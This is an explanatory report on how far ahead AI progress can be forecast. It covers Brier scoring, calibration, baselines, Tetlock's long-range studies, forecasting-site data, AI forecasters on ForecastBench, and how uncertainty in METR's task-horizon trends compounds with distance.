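# How far ahead AI progress can be forecast, and why six months is easier than several years

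## What a forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

A forecast of AI progress is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do at some future time, or what effects they will have. Some forecasts cover the next few months, such as the next model release or the next record on a test. Others concern the 2030s and beyond, especially the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people at most or all cognitive work, though the definition varies between forecasts. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and learning the outcome. Most methods for grading forecasts come from meteorology, where the outcome is known within days and people have debated how to score forecasts since the 1880s.

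The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a near and a far forecast of the length of task that AI models can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this length by the time a skilled human would need for a task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR calls it the "time horizon", but this report uses "task horizon" to avoid confusion with the forecast horizon. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model had a task horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The experts' median (middle) forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, roughly eight months away. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that some model would reach 8 hours by 2030, up to five years away.

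The institute put the same questions to experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The three groups' median answers to the near-term question were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On the longer-term question, superforecasters said 2028, experts said 2030 and the public said 2037.

A reader can check the near-term forecast by looking up how the same people did on similar questions that have already closed, or by waiting until January. Neither check works for the long-term forecast, which January won't settle. The institute's panel began work only in the summer of 2025, so it has no five-year record. Agreement among forecasters doesn't make up for a missing record either. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a model with a task horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the best result had nearly reached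 the experts' year-end figure with more than seven months to go.

### What makes a forecast checkable

Both forecasts can be proved wrong, unlike most public statements about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which introduced the institute's panel of 339 experts, that debates about AI rarely end in precise, falsifiable forecasts. In December 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a conference that public expectations of AI would be completely different by the close of 2027, as Rediff's *Sam Altman Predicts AI Will Fuel* (2026) reported. He gave a date, but no probability and no way to test the claim. The former CIA director David Petraeus was somewhat more specific when he predicted that language models would reach the level of "a great Nobel laureate" by the end of 2026, in remarks carried by NDTV Profit's *Nobel Laureate-Level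 AI Model By December?* (2026). He roughly named an ability, but didn't specify which laureate's work the model must match or who decides.

A checkable forecast needs a date, a probability or a range, and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the answer is true or false, or what number it is. Forecasters say that a question "resolves" when someone applies those rules. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe a "clairvoyance test" for such rules in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The rules pass if a clairvoyant should be able to answer the question without asking what any of its words mean. Metaculus, a forecasting website, requires written criteria for every question and has moderators apply them.

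Writing a forecasting question about AGI that can later be settled takes some work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. No single test could settle whether such a system exists, so the institute made the answer depend on whether more than half of the panelists agree that it does. Strictly, the experts are therefore forecasting the result of a future vote.

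The share of a panel expected to choose an outcome can differ from the probability of that outcome. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that an earlier question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress had confused the two. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would pick each scenario at the end of 2030, then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, including a 23% chance of "rapid" progress. Someone who is sure that the rapid scenario will not happen, but expects 23% of the panel to say that it did, would also answer 23%.

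Some forecasts also carry a condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 there will be an AI researcher so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team working without AI. They assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies deliberately slow AI progress by a substantial amount, the forecast no longer applies, and it can't be counted as right or wrong.

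Good criteria can still fail if their source stops providing usable data. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, which is a problem for any question that depends on METR's figures in 2030. A question can also resolve "yes" while the broader claim people drew from it is false. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that task horizons measured on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. If he is right, the experts' 8-hour forecast could come true on METR's tasks well before anyone sees the same ability in an office.

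### Scoring a probability

Once a question has resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the US Weather Bureau meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed. Write the stated probability as p, and the outcome as o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is (p − o)², averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. (Brier's own version also counted the probability of the event not happening, so his figures are twice today's.)

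A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. If events given a 90% chance happen exactly 70% of the time, the average score is also 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, so a forecaster who always says 90% has to be right more than 70% of the time to beat one who always says 50%.

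Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 90% and 0.30 if she says 100%. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they thought.

### Beating a baseline

A low Brier score alone is weak evidence of skill, because some questions are easy. Skill is the improvement over a baseline, a simple rule that needs no insight, such as "nothing changes" or "the past frequency continues". JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group on checking weather forecasts, gives the standard formula, which divides the forecaster's Brier score by the baseline's and subtracts the result from 1. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who only ties with the baseline gets 0.

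In an example from Brier's paper, ten rain forecasts scored 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 0.55, although ten forecasts are far too few to prove much.

Rare events are where people most easily fool themselves. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, set out as follows:

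| Finley's forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Those forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.018, which looks excellent but reflects no knowledge of the weather. Similarly, someone who predicts every month that no dramatic AI breakthrough will come in the next thirty days will build up an accurate record but miss any breakthrough that does come.

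The baseline also has to suit the quantity being forecast. "No change" is hard to beat for tornadoes but easy to beat for a quantity that grows fast. Applied to METR's task horizon on April 20, 2026, it gave a forecast of 1.5 hours, which was wrong by a factor of two within three weeks. A fairer baseline would extend the past rate of growth. The baseline has to fit the forecast horizon as well. If an event has a steady 5% chance of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so "it won't happen" is a much safer forecast for one year than for five.

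### Calibration and discrimination

Finley's forecasts still showed some skill. A tornado came 28% of the time when he forecast one and less than 1% of the time when he forecast none. Giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't is called discrimination. A simple measure of it is the average probability a forecaster gave to events that happened minus the average for events that didn't. Someone who makes the same forecast every day scores zero on this measure, no matter how often he is right.

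A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single outcome gives almost no evidence about whether 70% was the right probability.

A forecaster can be good at calibration or discrimination without being good at both. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed only half of those that put its chance at 80% or more, so the calibration was poor. But rain followed just 7% of the forecasts below 20%, so the forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones. A person who says "30%" every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

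Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because a user who knows that a forecaster's "90%" usually means 50% can adjust the numbers. If Finley had replaced his flat yes and no with the frequencies in the table, 28% and 0.9%, his Brier score would have been 0.0153. A baseline that gives every occasion the overall tornado frequency of 1.8% scores 0.0179, so his skill would have been about 0.14. His actual yes-or-no answers, read as 100% and 0%, do worse than the baseline. The calculation somewhat overstates what he could have achieved, because nobody knew those frequencies beforehand. Adjusting the numbers doesn't help a forecaster who cannot discriminate, because the forecasts contain no information to recover.

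Easy questions can also inflate a forecaster's discrimination score. Tetlock and colleagues point out that it took no special skill to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build nuclear weapons. Anyone would look skilled on a set of such comparisons, so the researchers chose subjects where change was uncommon but not extremely rare.

### The limit of predictability

The limit of predictability for a kind of forecast is the forecast horizon beyond which it is no better than its baseline, meaning its skill has fallen to zero. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, uses a looser definition, the distance at which forecasts are no better than random guessing. Random guessing is easier to beat than a well-chosen baseline, so this definition tends to put the limit further out.

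Each kind of forecast has its own limit. Tetlock and colleagues think it far-fetched that anyone could name the US president 25 years ahead, but less far-fetched that someone could say which national borders are likely to move. In practice, the limit has to be estimated from records of past forecasts, and it varies by subject. Beyond the limit, the honest forecast is the baseline, which is what Brier recommended to anyone without skill.

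Even this comparison is often impossible for long-range forecasts. In a 2019 review that niplav quotes, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser explains that people state such forecasts too loosely to judge, seldom attach a probability, and usually leave nothing to use as a baseline.

### Accuracy, confidence and credibility

Accuracy is how close a forecast came to the outcome. Confidence is how narrow a range the forecaster gave, or how close the stated probability was to 0% or 100%. Credibility can mean how much the forecaster's record justifies relying on them, or how much people actually do. People often confuse the three, most commonly by taking confidence as a sign of accuracy.

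In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a highly confident forecast. Even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from a METR report that the factor was about 1.7. If that is correct, the August forecast earns a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible. The factor is uncertain because they inferred it from a METR estimate with wide margins, but anyone can score the forecast because they published a probability.

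An accurate forecast can still be useless. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps nobody. Similarly, a forecast that AGI will arrive "between next year and 2100" has a good chance of coming true but is little help to anyone making a decision. The usual remedy, given in lecture slides from CUSO, a group of universities in western Switzerland, is to make the range as narrow as calibration allows.

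The range in a long-term forecast can still be very wide. Assuming that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the institute's experts put a 25% chance on its coming by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The middle half of their probability covers 26 years, an average of about 2% per year. A headline saying "experts predict AGI in 2050" would therefore name a single year to which the experts gave only about a 2% chance. The range may prove wrong too, but a reader can reasonably give it some weight because it reflects the experts' uncertainty.

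## How far ahead past forecasts have been better than guessing

The best-known claim about how far ahead events can be predicted is that experts do no better than chance beyond about five years. It rests on Expert Political Judgment, a project in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected specialists' forecasts of political and economic events in the late twentieth century and graded them in a 2005 book. Tetlock repeated a version of the claim in 2015, writing that the experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". Luke Muehlhauser quotes this line in his 2019 review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

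Forecast accuracy can fall toward chance without reaching it. Each question in Tetlock's project had a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would stay the same, expand or contract, so he knew exactly how often random guesses would be right. When Muehlhauser looked up the scores, the gap between short-term forecasts (one or two years) and long-term ones (mostly three to five) was smaller than he had assumed. Only a few ten-year forecasts, and no 25-year ones, had come due in time for the book.

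In their 2023 paper on slow-moving variables, Tetlock and colleagues corrected the claim that forecasting is futile beyond three or five years. They write that the original project had no data bearing directly on that question. Accuracy did fall for more distant forecasts, at a rate that varied by region, period and subject. Specialists also struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and to beat predictions based on past frequencies for changes of leader, policy and economic indicators.

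### Forecasts that took 25 years to grade

In a small side exercise in the same project, Tetlock collected longer-range forecasts. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if the country had also carried out a verifiable test explosion. Each year's list had 21 entries. In 1997 he added 40 questions about whether particular countries would lose territory to a secessionist movement or have their borders changed by force or negotiation. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

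Three countries on the nuclear lists tested nuclear weapons: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. On the border list, 9 of the 40 questions ended in a change. The table gives the average Brier scores that Tetlock and colleagues report. The baseline is a forecaster who always states the true frequency of change for that period. It is hard to beat because nobody could have known those frequencies in 1988 or 1997.

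| Subject | Years ahead | How often change came | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three distances, experts on nuclear proliferation had an average error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts. Experts on borders did slightly worse than non-experts, with an average error of 0.097 compared with 0.092, though the difference could easily be chance. Error also grew faster on borders, by about 0.005 a year compared with 0.002 on nuclear proliferation.

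Forecasting error can grow over longer periods without skill shrinking. The proliferation experts' Brier score more than doubled between 5 and 25 years, yet at five years they only tied with the baseline, because just one of the 42 nuclear questions had ended in a change, which left almost nothing to predict. The standard skill formula, which divides their scores by the baseline's, gives a skill of about zero at 5 years, two thirds at 10 and one half at 25. For borders, it gives about a third at 5 and 10 years and only about 0.1 at 25. These figures are rough because the published scores have two decimal places. They suggest that the limit for forecasting border changes may lie not far past 25 years, while forecasts of nuclear proliferation were not yet close to their limit.

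Tetlock and colleagues get more hopeful figures by fitting a curve to the errors and extending it. They project that border forecasts would match a flat 50% guess just after 50 years, and that the proliferation experts would still beat that guess at 100. But 50% is a very weak forecast for events this rare. Compared with a guess based on the true frequencies, the border forecasts had already lost most of their advantage by year 25. A baseline that someone could have used in 1997 would be better than the 50% guess but worse than the true frequencies, so the point at which forecasts stop beating it would also fall between those two limits.

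The proliferation experts did better mostly because they were better at distinguishing countries that would test a nuclear weapon from those that wouldn't. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test one and 9% to the rest, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea tested a weapon nine years later. The paper's explanation is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody understands as well what makes borders change.

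Many forecasters also underestimated how a steady risk adds up. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years raised their estimates for longer periods by too little. The proliferation experts came closest to getting this right. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy at every time range, most of all at 25 years.

The evidence is thin, however. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as proliferation experts, and the experts' success depends on three countries. They spent about a minute on each country. Answers had to be given in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to write zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros.

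Forecasts can also be scored only against the one history that happened. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the non-experts put it at 13%. There was no such attack, so the experts look better on that question too. If there had been one before 2007, the non-experts would have scored better on nuclear war, with an average Brier score of 0.73 compared with the experts' 0.85.

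### Radical sceptics and moderate meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues call the two sides in the dispute over long-range forecasting radical sceptics and moderate meliorists. Radical sceptics think that societies are so sensitive to small accidents that nobody can foresee where they will be in decades. If a group of experts does well on one subject, the sceptics put it down to luck that won't last. Moderate meliorists (a meliorist thinks things can be improved) expect some subjects to be predictable and others not. They accept that even the best forecaster can be wrong after a sudden shock, but think some systems are stable enough for knowledge to improve forecasts decades ahead.

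Sceptics can fairly say that the study favoured the meliorists, because the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects and the years after 1997 were fairly calm for nuclear weapons. Many of the nuclear questions were also easy, since any attentive newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden or Brazil. The meliorists have a good answer to this last point, which is that the proliferation experts still beat the others when the researchers counted only the three countries that did test a weapon, and again when they added Iran, which had come close by 2022.

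Meliorists have more trouble explaining the forecasts about borders, where expertise added nothing. Hurried working conditions don't explain the result, because the proliferation experts worked under the same conditions and did well. Meliorists can still argue that the study of borders is a less developed science, which is plausible but easy to say once the results are known.

The paper mainly criticises both sides for not saying beforehand what result would change their minds. It suggests betting on the size of the experts' advantage, measured in standard deviations. Sceptics might expect zero beyond five years, give or take 0.1, and meliorists 0.2, give or take 0.15. The proliferation experts' advantage was 0.4, which exceeds the sceptics' estimate by four times their margin and the meliorists' by about 1.3 times theirs. But nobody made those bets in 1997, and the border result would have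 favoured the sceptics.

The nuclear result shows that long-range forecasting skill can exist. It doesn't show how common such skill is, because the researchers picked two subjects where they thought forecasters might have it. Typical questions about fast-changing fields, including AI, are unlike the questions on either subject.

### The record at about one year

Tetlock's next large study, the Good Judgment Project, which produced the superforecasters, had far more forecasts but much shorter horizons, mostly one to six months. Its final-year report to IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, was never published, but Muehlhauser got permission to reproduce a chart from it showing accuracy by how far ahead the forecasts looked. The chart shows roughly how often forecasters put more than 50% on the answer that proved right. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

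Ordinary forecasters did approximately no better than chance about 375 days before a question closed, so their limit on these questions was about a year. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance at that distance, and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Both groups were nearly always right just before closing. The chart ends before superforecasters' accuracy falls to chance. Muehlhauser thinks the curve is compatible with their accuracy falling "fairly slowly" over longer periods, but adds that nobody can know from this data.

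Forecasts score better near a question's closing date partly because many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, and the time left for it to happen shrinks every day. Suppose an event has a steady 5% chance of happening each month. On January 1, its chance of happening by the end of December is about 46%, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect a Brier score of about 0.25. If it still hasn't happened by December 1, the chance is 5% and the expected score falls to below 0.05. The forecaster's score improves because eleven months have passed without the event, even though she has learned nothing about its causes and can't see any further ahead.

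### Why old predictions don't settle the matter

Grading the many predictions people made decades ago would be quicker than waiting to see whether new ones come true. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, but the few systematic studies he found had serious flaws. He then paid for a new study, and judged that nobody should draw major conclusions from it either.

Two forecasts from 1964 show how loose the wording could be. One was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. The other was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be.

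Precise forecasts can be hard to grade too. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers found two sources, but neither had a figure for exactly 2000, and it wasn't clear what counted as a city. To grade a 1967 forecast of the US population aged 14 and over, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

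The people who made these predictions also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever checked whether the predictions were right. Hardly any of the exercises had several people or methods competing on the same questions, so even if the predictions were accurate, it would be hard to tell why.

He also doubts how far the better studies apply elsewhere. Tetlock's team worded its questions carefully and chose ones for which past frequencies were available. Open Philanthropy's staff write their own forecasts quickly while considering a grant, often about things that have never happened. Anyone forecasting a new technology is in a situation more like the staff's than like that of Tetlock's experts.

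The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. Supporters of long-range forecasting list old predictions that came true, and skeptics list embarrassing ones. Neither list helps establish how far ahead forecasts are better than guessing, because nobody knows how many other predictions were left out.

### Why distant questions can look easier

Forecasting websites keep complete records, so they should avoid the problem of selective memory. The writer niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, a less strict site where any user can write a question and judge the answer. Brier scores had almost no correlation with how far ahead the forecasts were made (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook), although one would expect forecasts made further ahead to score worse.

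A separate analysis of PredictionBook by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that, surprisingly, forecasts made more than five years ahead had a better average Brier score (0.140) than those made less than a year ahead (0.162). Differences in users' experience don't seem to explain this, because the mix of users was much the same at every distance. Experience did matter a great deal overall, with people who made a single forecast averaging 0.245, barely better than giving every question a 50% chance, and those who made more than a hundred averaging 0.153.

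The puzzle disappears among forecasts on the same question, where niplav found that later forecasts were generally more accurate. Each extra month between forecast and resolution added about 0.09 to the Brier score on a typical Metaculus question and about 0.07 on the busier PredictionBook questions.

Both results can be true because people ask different things about the near and the distant future. Suppose a site has two questions, each with an early and a late forecast:

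| Question | Time before the answer | Forecast | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a disputed bill pass this month? | 30 days | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Will a disputed bill pass this month? | 1 day | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Will France leave the EU within five years? | 5 years | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Will France leave the EU within five years? | 1 year | 3% | No | 0.0009 |

On each question the later forecast is better. But the two forecasts made a year or more ahead average about 0.005, and the two made within a month average 0.145, so pooling all four would make forecasts look more accurate the further ahead they were made. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The averages differ because the bill was a close call and the French question wasn't, not because of the forecast horizon.

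The PredictionBook figures fit this explanation. Rethink Priorities also calculated the Brier score that each set of forecasts would have earned if perfectly calibrated, which is lower when the forecasts are closer to 0% or 100%. This score fell from 0.138 for forecasts under a year to 0.118 for those over five years, nearly the same drop as in the real scores. People gave more extreme answers to the distant questions, and the questions were easy enough that this didn't hurt their scores.

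Users still expected events to happen more often than they did, especially on the longer questions. Most of the questions asked whether a particular event would happen, and it can be hard to call a plausible-sounding event unlikely when it has years to occur. A forecaster can correct for this by starting from how often similar events have happened before.

Attempts to estimate a limit directly from this kind of data fail badly. niplav fitted two curves, both assuming that accuracy falls with distance until it matches that of a 50% guess. One curve put the limit at 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. The other put it at 75 days for Metaculus and less than one day for PredictionBook. Half of the forecasts on each site were for no more than about four months ahead, so the long-range figures depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

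### Testing for the limit directly

Economists have an easier task because they forecast the same quantity, such as the growth of a country's output, year after year and at many distances. The mix of questions doesn't change, so they can measure the error at each distance and look for where the forecast stops beating a baseline.

*How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2021) presents formal tests for the point at which forecasts become no better than always predicting the quantity's average value. Suppose growth averages 2% a year and typically strays from that by 2 percentage points. Always forecasting 2% gives an average squared error of 2², or 4, which is the variance of growth. A forecaster who typically misses by 1 point has an average squared error of 1, so she has removed three quarters of the uncertainty. Her misses grow as she looks further ahead, and once they typically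 reach 2 points, her forecast is no better than the average.

That average is calculated with hindsight, like the baseline in the 25-year study, so a second version of the test uses only the average of the figures known at the time of the forecast. In both versions, a forecast can look slightly better than the baseline by luck, particularly when there are few years of data. The tests therefore assume that forecasts beyond a certain distance contain no information, and check whether the record is strong enough to reject that assumption. The simplest test is whether growth tends to be higher when forecasters say it will be.

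Economic forecasts typically become uninformative after "just a few quarters", according to *Bundesbank paper asks 'how far can we forecast?'*, a Central Banking news report on an earlier version of the study. But Breitung and Knüppel note in *The trouble with predictions* (2018) that since 2016, staff at the euro area's central banks have published projections for up to twelve quarters (three years) ahead.

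*How Far Ahead Can We Forecast?* (Lahiri and Isiklar, 2006) used monthly surveys from 1989 to 2004 in which professional forecasters in 18 developed countries repeatedly predicted each economic growth figure, starting 24 months ahead. Their forecasts had little value beyond 18 months. The biggest single improvement came at about 14 months ahead, so putting off a decision helps most around that point.

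The limit also differed between countries. In another version of the paper, Isiklar and Lahiri report that 24-month forecasts beat a "no change" forecast in only seven of the 18 countries, including the United States, Germany and Canada. "No change" is a weak benchmark at long range. For a quantity that moves around a stable average, assuming that today's value will continue can give up to twice the squared error of forecasting the average.

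Professional forecasters of economic growth do no better than guessing beyond about a year and a half, while a few experts on nuclear proliferation still did much better 25 years ahead. The economists have better data, more practice and quicker feedback, but growth changes direction every few years, whereas very few countries ever build a nuclear weapon. This suggests that how fast a subject changes matters more than the forecaster's ability.

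### AI systems as forecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing competition that compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system, which led the others, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them.

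Software generates some of the competition's questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction websites and often concern one-off events. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026, which is unsurprising because these questions reward looking up many numbers and working out past frequencies. Cassi's system has since also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the website questions, where judgement counts for more.

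"Parity" here means that the test did not detect a difference in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15%. The comparison is also indirect, because the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and estimates how they would have done on later questions. It warns that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new answers in autumn 2026.

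New AI systems are ranked on very short-range forecasts. A system enters a preliminary ranking once at least 225 of its data questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, and joins the main ranking after 50 days. At that point its score includes only forecasts made 50 days ahead or less. Longer questions count only as they resolve, so a recent system's rank depends heavily on how well it forecasts a few weeks ahead. Superforecasters have a record of beating chance a year ahead, but the AI systems that now match them are too new to have one, and their five-year forecasts won't come due until the 2030s.

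## Why uncertainty grows with distance

Forecasts get worse with distance for several reasons. Random surprises add up slowly, a mistake about the growth rate adds up faster, and a change in whatever drives the trend can ruin a forecast at any time. Most of these problems are small at six months and large at five years.

### Shocks accumulate

Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly, stepping forward for heads and back for tails. After two tosses, there are four equally likely outcomes: one leaves them two steps ahead, one leaves them two steps behind, and two leave them back at the start. The average squared distance from the start is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. Each further toss adds 1, so after ten tosses the average squared distance is 10, and a typical distance is √10, or about 3.2 steps. In this process, called a random walk, the typical distance grows with the square root of the number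 of steps because steps in opposite directions partly cancel.

Shocks to AI progress occur when, for example, a training method works better than expected or a shipment of chips arrives late. If these shocks are independent, their effects last, and the typical shock in half a year has size σ, then the typical error they cause grows with the square root of the time ahead: σ at six months, 1.41σ at one year and 3.16σ at five years.

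This assumes that the effects of a shock last. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares two ways of extending a trend in a technology's cost. One fits a fixed line to past costs and treats every departure from it as temporary. The other starts from the latest cost and applies the average past growth rate, which assumes that a shock changes the cost permanently. Starting from the latest cost was more accurate on average, especially for short-range forecasts.

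### The growth rate is uncertain too

Even a forecaster who starts from the latest value has to estimate the growth rate from the past. Farmer and Lafond worked out how much error this adds. They used logarithms, which turn steady percentage growth into a steady addition. Let y be the logarithm of the quantity, μ its true average growth per period, and τ the number of periods ahead. Then

y(t + τ) = y(t) + μτ + the sum of τ future shocks.

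Nobody knows μ, so the forecaster uses the average of the last m changes, written μ̂, and predicts y(t) + μ̂τ. Subtracting the prediction from the outcome gives

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of τ future shocks.

Each shock has a variance (average squared size) of σ², so the future shocks contribute τσ². The average of m past changes misses the true growth rate with a variance of σ²/m. The forecast multiplies that miss by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving τ²σ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

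error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The table applies this to half-year periods and a three-year record, so m = 6.

| Distance | Typical error from shocks alone | Typical error with an uncertain growth rate | Share of error variance due to the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.00σ | 1.08σ | 14% |
| 1 year | 1.41σ | 1.63σ | 25% |
| 3 years | 2.45σ | 3.46σ | 50% |
| 5 years | 3.16σ | 5.16σ | 63% |

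Uncertainty about the growth rate adds little to the forecast error at six months. At three years, the length of the record, it adds as much as all the future shocks combined, and beyond that it adds more. If σ is 0.2, so that a typical half-year shock moves the quantity by about 22%, a typical forecast is off by a factor of 1.24 at six months and 2.8 at five years.

The forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same few observations. This multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated σ, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 5/3 for m = 6. The typical errors rise to 1.39σ at six months and 6.67σ at five years. The range widens by the same proportion at every distance, so this correction doesn't explain why uncertainty grows with distance.

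Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. From various past dates, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, estimating the growth rate each time from the previous five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with distance at about the rate the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to shocks tending to come in runs, with one better-than-average year often following another. Once they allowed for this, the formula fitted well. With the same allowance, the typical error in the table would stay at about 1.1σ at six months but rise to 6.8σ at five years, although nobody knows whether shocks to AI progress come in similar runs.

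The test somewhat overstated how reliable trends are, because Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had clearly improved over the whole record. They dropped 13 of 66, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster partway through the record wouldn't have known which ones to drop. They also found that faster-improving technologies were more erratic. METR's task horizon has grown faster than any of the 53 technologies they kept improved, which is a reason to expect large surprises.

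### METR's doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of how quickly task horizons at 50% success double. The doubling time was 88.6 days for models released since 2024, 130.8 days for those released since 2023 and 196.5 days for the whole series from 2019. The next table shows how many times longer the task horizon becomes if each rate continues.

| Distance | Doubling every 88.6 days | Doubling every 130.8 days | Doubling every 196.5 days | Fastest divided by slowest |
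|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 17 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 years | 5,250 | 330 | 48 | 110 |

The best model in the January table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a task horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. Six months of growth would bring that to about 22 hours at the fastest rate in the table, or 10 hours at the slowest. Both would be striking progress, and a plan made for one wouldn't be badly wrong for the other. Three years of growth would bring it to about 14 working years at the fastest rate, or six working weeks at the slowest. An AI that can do a large part of someone's career is very different from one that can do a six-week project.

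The disagreement grows by a factor of 2.2 every half-year, which compounds to a factor of about 110 after three years. METR gave a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, and even forecasts based on the two ends of that range differ by a factor of about 11 after three years. The range reflects how the estimate might change with a new set of tasks, but not the possibility that progress speeds up or slows down.

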